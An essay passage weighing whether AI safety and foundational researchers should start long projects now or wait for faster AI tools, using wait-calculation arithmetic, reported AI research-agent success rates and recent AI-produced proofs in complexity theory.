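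One MIRI staff member recorded a dissent from the change of course in the strategy update, arguing that research was the institute's greater strength in the medium to long term. This person wanted MIRI to draw on agent foundations for theory that could support safety standards, preferably backed by experiments. That would have connected the mathematics to a practical decision.

Garrabrant and others have since joined a new team at Resolution, an organisation that works on automating alignment research. Gillen, in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, gives two main reasons for continuing. One is that most engineers can reason precisely about situations nobody has seen, but AI developers can't do this for a system that will go on learning and changing itself. A bridge builder, for example, can calculate whether a design will carry a load before the bridge exists. The other reason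 is curiosity, because researchers who want only a quick safety benefit may avoid the deepest confusions. Gillen concedes that the work is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence comes soon, and ranks efforts to delay it above this work.

That concession makes the defence more believable but also limits it. If a programme needs fifteen years and has a one-in-four chance of getting them, its success would have to be worth four times as much as that of an equally promising project that is sure to finish in time. Some theory may well be worth that much, but Gillen's argument justifies a small group of specialists better than it justifies moving most safety researchers into the field.

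### Fundamental or merely abstract?

Logical induction and the hallucination bound are both theorems about simplified systems, but the hallucination bound is more useful because it accounts for real systems that meet its assumptions only roughly. It includes a term, δ, for miscalibration. If a model is slightly miscalibrated, δ is small and the bound drops by that amount. Researchers can estimate δ by comparing the model's own text with samples of real text. Logical induction has no such measure, so nobody can say how much of its guarantee a system keeps if it follows the method for a week instead of forever.

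Before starting a long theoretical project, a researcher should be able to name a measurable property of a real system that determines whether the result will apply. It also helps to say what someone would do differently with the answer. "How does the reward curve depend on the amount of preference data?" meets these criteria easily, because a developer could use the answer to decide how many ratings to buy or when to stop training. "Would an ideal reasoner trust a more intelligent version of itself?" doesn't yet, but it could become a fundamental question if someone worked out how far from ideal a reasoner can be before the answer changes.

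This test would sometimes reject a theory that later proves useful, because nobody can foresee every application. The rule about facts that appear only once goes back to Alan Turing, whose colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953, seventy years before Kalai and Vempala applied it to language models. Turing wanted to know how likely the next item in a sample is to be one not seen before. The question is very general, but he asked it as a wartime codebreaker and could check the answer against the next batch of messages.

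## Starting now or waiting for better AI

Someone can accept that principles outlast individual models and still doubt that people should spend years looking for them. If AI will soon do years of research in weeks, a long project that begins today may be only half finished when AI produces the same result. This could happen even if the result meets every criterion of durability. Astronomers worked out the mathematics of this problem in 1999, partly as a joke.

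### When a delay saves time

That December, Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues considered when to buy a computer for a very long calculation in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*. They assumed that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months, a form of Moore's law. A team that spends its whole budget today can't upgrade later, so they correctly concluded that it can finish a long enough calculation sooner by waiting to buy a faster machine.

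Suppose the work would take N months at today's speed, speed doubles every D months, and the team waits s months before starting:

total time = s + N × 2^(−s/D)

The first month of waiting costs a month and shortens the work by about N × ln 2 ÷ D months, where ln 2 is about 0.693. Waiting therefore pays only when:

N > D ÷ ln 2

If computer speed doubles every 18 months (D = 18), the threshold is 26 months, and anyone with a shorter calculation should start at once. For a longer one, the best plan is to wait until computers are fast enough to do it in 26 months. If a calculation would take 41.2 months on today's machine, a team that waits a year before starting will finish 3.25 months earlier than one that starts immediately.

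Nobody has measured a doubling time for AI-assisted research in general. If it is six months, the threshold drops to 8.7 months, far below the length of a 24-month project. That project would finish soonest if it started after a wait of about 8.8 months, and it would take 17.5 months in total, including the wait.

This assumes that researchers keep the tools they start with. Most people who use AI get the new model when it comes out, in the middle of whatever they are doing. If their speed rises steadily, the total time is:

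total time = (D ÷ ln 2) × ln(1 + N × ln 2 ÷ D)

For the same project, that is about 11.5 months.

| Plan for a 24-month project | Speed compared with today | Finished after |
|---|---|---|
| Start now and keep today's tools | 1 | 24 months |
| Wait 8.8 months, then keep the tools of that date | 2.8 | 17.5 months |
| Start now and upgrade once, after 8.8 months | 1, then 2.8 | 14.3 months |
| Start now and keep upgrading | Rises from 1 to 3.8 | 11.5 months |

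Starting now and upgrading is better than waiting for any values of N and D, because the person who waits gets nothing done in the meantime. Waiting is better only if the early work can't use the later tools. That can happen if a team spends a year writing software that a later AI replaces with something incompatible, or if the AI finds a different route to the answer that makes the first half of the work irrelevant.

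A spaceship is the extreme case, since its crew can't change engines after launch. Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, used a "wait calculation" to find the best time to leave for Barnard's Star, six light years away. If growth continues at about 1.4 percent a year, that time is in about 635 years, for a journey of 145 years, according to Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020). Kennedy describes a trap in which civilisations keep postponing the trip because they expect faster ships to overtake the first one. They can avoid it by leaving at the calculated time, because waiting longer would only delay their arrival.

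Researchers can fall into a similar trap if they count only their own labour. In the example, waiting 8.8 months reduces the labour from 11.5 months to 8.7. After a two-year wait, the tools would be 16 times as fast and the whole project would take six weeks. By that measure it is always better to wait a little longer, so researchers who relied on it would never start. But an answer is usually worth more if it comes sooner, which is the reason to start.

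### If the faster tools don't arrive

*Simulations* (2012), an article on computer simulation in physics, uses the same waiting rule but warns that Moore's law is only an extrapolation and will fail at some point. Suppose a team waits 8.8 months because it expects its tools to double in speed every six months, but they actually take 18 months to double. When the team starts, its tools are only 1.4 times as fast, and it finishes 25.9 months after it began waiting. It would have finished in 24 months if it had started at once and never upgraded, and in 17 months if it had started at once and kept upgrading.

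People who advise waiting for AI usually expect a sudden jump. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, about 15 months away. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an AI can do the 24-month project in one month from then on, and that otherwise nothing changes. A team that starts now gets its answer after 16 or 24 months, an average of 20, while a team that waits gets it after 16 or 39, an average of 27.5. But the team that starts now might spend 15 months on work that an AI then does in one, so starting now makes sense only if the earlier answer is worth that risk. Kennedy argues that voyagers should plan around the known growth rate and not delay in the hope of a breakthrough, in a closing paragraph quoted by the space blog Centauri Dreams.

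### What AI can already do in a laboratory

In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", by which it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In a November report with the same main title, it estimated that in October its agents completed, without anyone stepping in, 46 percent of the two-to-four-hour tasks researchers gave them, up from 23 percent in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The mix of tasks changed over those months, so part of the rise may come from researchers getting better at choosing which tasks to hand over.

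The success rate varies greatly by type of work. Udinmwen reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) that agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared OpenAI's internal data with forecasts based on benchmarks. Extrapolating from benchmarks implies that, on 1 September, the best AI can complete 26.7-hour tasks 80 percent of the time. Naam's central estimate for real work inside OpenAI is 133 times shorter, or about twelve minutes.

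A two-year project contains hundreds of such tasks. If an agent had to get ten in a row right, with a 46 percent chance at each, it would succeed less than once in two thousand attempts. But if a computer can check each answer, the agent can try again. Five independent attempts at one task give a 95 percent chance of at least one success. This may be why AI has advanced much faster in mathematics than one would expect from the laboratory figures, since a program can check a proof line by line. It also means theorists are more likely to be overtaken than most other researchers.

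Individual scientists already report large time savings. The Harvard physicist Schwartz used AI to finish a paper in two weeks that would otherwise have taken three to five months, according to Harvard FAS's *Inquiry & Impact*. That is a speed-up of roughly six to eleven times, but it comes from one project and relies on an estimate of how long the work would have taken without AI.

People at OpenAI still set the research priorities, and in interviews they complained about the agents' research judgment. They said that humans came up with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but that OpenAI's coding agent Codex had helped generate key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their edge in ideas. A long project that depends on human judgment is therefore safer today than one that depends on routine coding, but this may not be true in three years.

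### The hypotheses that fell in October

Computer scientists have spent decades studying how fast a program can possibly solve a problem. Much of that work assumed hypotheses that most of them believed but nobody had proved. One concerned 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. For a list of n numbers, a known method takes about n² steps, and the hypothesis was that no method could get the exponent below 2. A similar hypothesis set the limit at n³ for all-pairs shortest paths (APSP), the problem of finding the shortest route between every two points in a network.

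In October 2026, Alman and Vassilevska Williams's *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* refuted both, lowering the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. An internal Anthropic model had produced the proof, which the two researchers simplified and strengthened. On 26 October, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that their models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi had proposed in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of setting n yes-or-no variables to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving up to three variables. Under the hypothesis, the worst-case solving time must grow exponentially with n.

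The evidence for these beliefs had been thin. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a post on the blog of the computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, reprints a draft from two years earlier on why people believed them. The reasons for 3SUM were personal opinion and the failure of many people to find a faster method, which the writer admitted was not mathematical evidence. Someone who builds on such a hypothesis is betting that nobody will succeed where others failed, and that bet became riskier once AI systems could try too.

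The hypotheses are false, but much of the work that used them is still correct. The draft counts around 15 to 20 problems that researchers had proved equivalent to 3SUM, and about as many equivalent to APSP. Each proof shows how to turn one problem into another. While people believed the hypotheses, the proofs implied that none of these problems had a substantially faster solution. Now the same proofs give a faster solution to all of them. Results about problems known only to be at least as hard as 3SUM lost the most. Computer scientists no longer have that reason to think those problems can't be solved faster, and the new method doesn't solve them faster either.

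The practical advice engineers took from these hypotheses, to stop looking for a much faster program, also remained correct. For a list of a million numbers, lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 removes about 1 percent of the steps, not counting any extra work the new method requires. *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026) reports that Anthropic's method for 3-SAT beats trying every combination only when there are more than 10^10,000 variables.

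Earlier human work also contributed to the refutation. *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026) cites methods for multiplying tables of numbers that Arnold Schönhage and Don Coppersmith published in 1981 and 1982, along with methods from 2009 to 2024 for converting one problem into another. Vassilevska Williams had found the same basic approach years before and tried it with a doctoral student, whose notes from 2023 describe failed attempts. After seeing the AI's proof, she found that publicly available Claude models could have reached the result in two simple prompts, given those notes and two older papers. Someone who already knew the answer chose the papers, so the test benefited from hindsight. Still, the failed attempts became useful once a better tool was available, as assumed in the arithmetic of upgrading.

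These points may not comfort the researchers affected. The news agency AFP summed up scientists' reactions in the headline *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026). The Fields medallist Hugo Duminil-Copin complained that the hundreds of AI-generated mathematics papers OpenAI released in early October had "annihilated" his research field, and he worried that the release would discourage young scholars (IBTimes UK, *Fields Medallist Says OpenAI's 700 AI-Generated Maths Papers Have 'Annihilated' His Research Field*, 2026). Even if all of a field's existing work keeps its value, a doctoral student still has to decide whether to spend the next four years in it.

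AI can also overtake researchers by proving what they already believed. Aaronson (2026) recounts in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that on 23 November, first Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP≠VNP, a conjecture that specialists had regarded since the late 1970s as a warm-up for the P≠NP problem. Research that assumed the conjecture now has stronger support, but anyone who was halfway through their own proof was beaten to it.

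After a proof is finished, someone still has to explain and check it. Landymore (2026) reports in *Mathematicians Can't Make Sense of How OpenAI's Agents Solved...* that in September, mathematicians were still trying to understand OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. OpenAI withdrew three of its October manuscripts within a day because of a sign error, and revised fourteen others. Specialists with years of experience are well placed to do this explaining and checking, though future models may take over some of it.

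### Choosing a direction or knowing more

The arithmetic treats a month of work as equally useful whenever it happens. The philosopher Toby Ord questioned this assumption in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, a 2014 article for the Global Priorities Project about work to prevent human extinction and similar catastrophes. Ord's main reason for waiting is "nearsightedness", meaning that people understand distant problems poorly. Someone who spends a decade on making AI safe may find that they chose the wrong part of the problem, or that later tools make the work much easier. Ord thought it plausible that specific research done too early has less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later.

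Other work is worth more if it comes early. A field heading the wrong way should change course before it has trained hundreds of people for the wrong task. Skills and organisations are useful for longer if people build them sooner, and a few early researchers can attract many others. Some research also has to happen in stages, just as builders can't start the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth. Ord was least sure about this reason, and fast AI may weaken it further by shortening the stages.

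For research on fundamentals, this suggests spending the first year finding out which question matters and what would count as an answer, and leaving long derivations for later. But the two kinds of work are hard to separate. One reader replied to Ord that people learn things from doing concrete research that they can't learn from planning it, and that interesting work attracts researchers to a field. The failed attempts on 3SUM fit the first point, because the notes recorded an approach that nobody would have found without trying to solve the problem.

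In *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), Ord estimated how much value a long project loses because AI might transform the world before the project pays off. Ord counts an AI as transformative if it could take over the world given the wrong goals and doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. Ord puts the chance of such an AI arriving within five years at about one in five, so a five-year project such as a book keeps about 80 percent of its expected value. The essay lists foundational research and doctorates among the activities that can pay off over such periods.

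The 80 percent figure is too high for some of that research. A model can overtake a mathematician before it transforms the world, as Anthropic's did when it refuted the 3SUM hypothesis. If a project's only value is in being the first to prove a theorem, that value depends on when an AI will be able to prove it, which may be long before AI transforms the world. The estimate fits better if the project also trains people or starts a new field, because those benefits remain even if an AI proves the theorem first.

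### Answers that somebody needs by a certain date

Sometimes a study can't wait because its answer is needed by a deadline. Suppose a company plans to release a new system in 12 months, and a regulator needs to know before then whether a method for monitoring it works. The research would take 24 months at today's speed. If tools double in speed every six months, a team that starts now and keeps upgrading finishes after 11.5 months, two weeks before the release. A team that follows the best waiting plan finishes more than five months after the release.

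A regulator also needs time to persuade others. Cotra (2026), in *Science and speculation*, points out that scientists as a group often take much longer to agree on the truth than individual scientists take to find it. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much human carbon dioxide emissions would warm the planet, but scientists took roughly another eighty years to reach a consensus. AI may speed up the calculations, but people will still want to examine the evidence before they accept an expensive rule.

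The deadline is strictest when the AI that would speed up the research is also the system being studied. OpenAI hopes that an automated AI researcher could also research alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. But it concedes that safety research may not keep pace with its models and that more capable systems can be harder to monitor. If a company asks such a system whether it is safe to use, people need a way to check the answer without trusting the system. They have to develop at least part of that method with today's tools.

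### Experiments that faster reasoning can't shorten

The argument for waiting also assumes that better AI speeds up the whole project. Much research on people and institutions includes periods that nobody can compress, such as a school year, an election cycle or the two years in which the Swedish screening trial waited for missed cancers to appear. Suppose such periods take F months and the remaining work takes A months at today's speed:

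total time = s + F + A × 2^(−s/D)

The fixed months, F, are the same whenever the project starts, so only the remaining months, A, count towards the threshold. With a doubling time of six months, a 24-month project with 16 fixed months has A = 8, which is below the threshold of 8.7, so the researchers should start at once. If only 12 months are fixed, the best wait is 2.8 months, and it saves only half a month. Researchers who wait can also miss the chance to record how people behaved before the technology changed.

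Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages. The researchers note that gains in some tasks may do little for science if other essential tasks remain bottlenecks. They can't tell from their data how serious the bottlenecks are, because they counted messages rather than hours saved and because everyone in the sample had joined a ChatGPT plan for researchers. All three researchers work for OpenAI or have a contract with it. Of the scientists who answered their survey, 98 percent expected AI to increase the rate of discovery in their field.

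AI may eventually shorten even some of the fixed periods. If it found a sign in pupils' work after three months that reliably predicted their results after two years, later trials could stop much earlier. But researchers would first have to check that sign against pupils' results in a full two-year trial.
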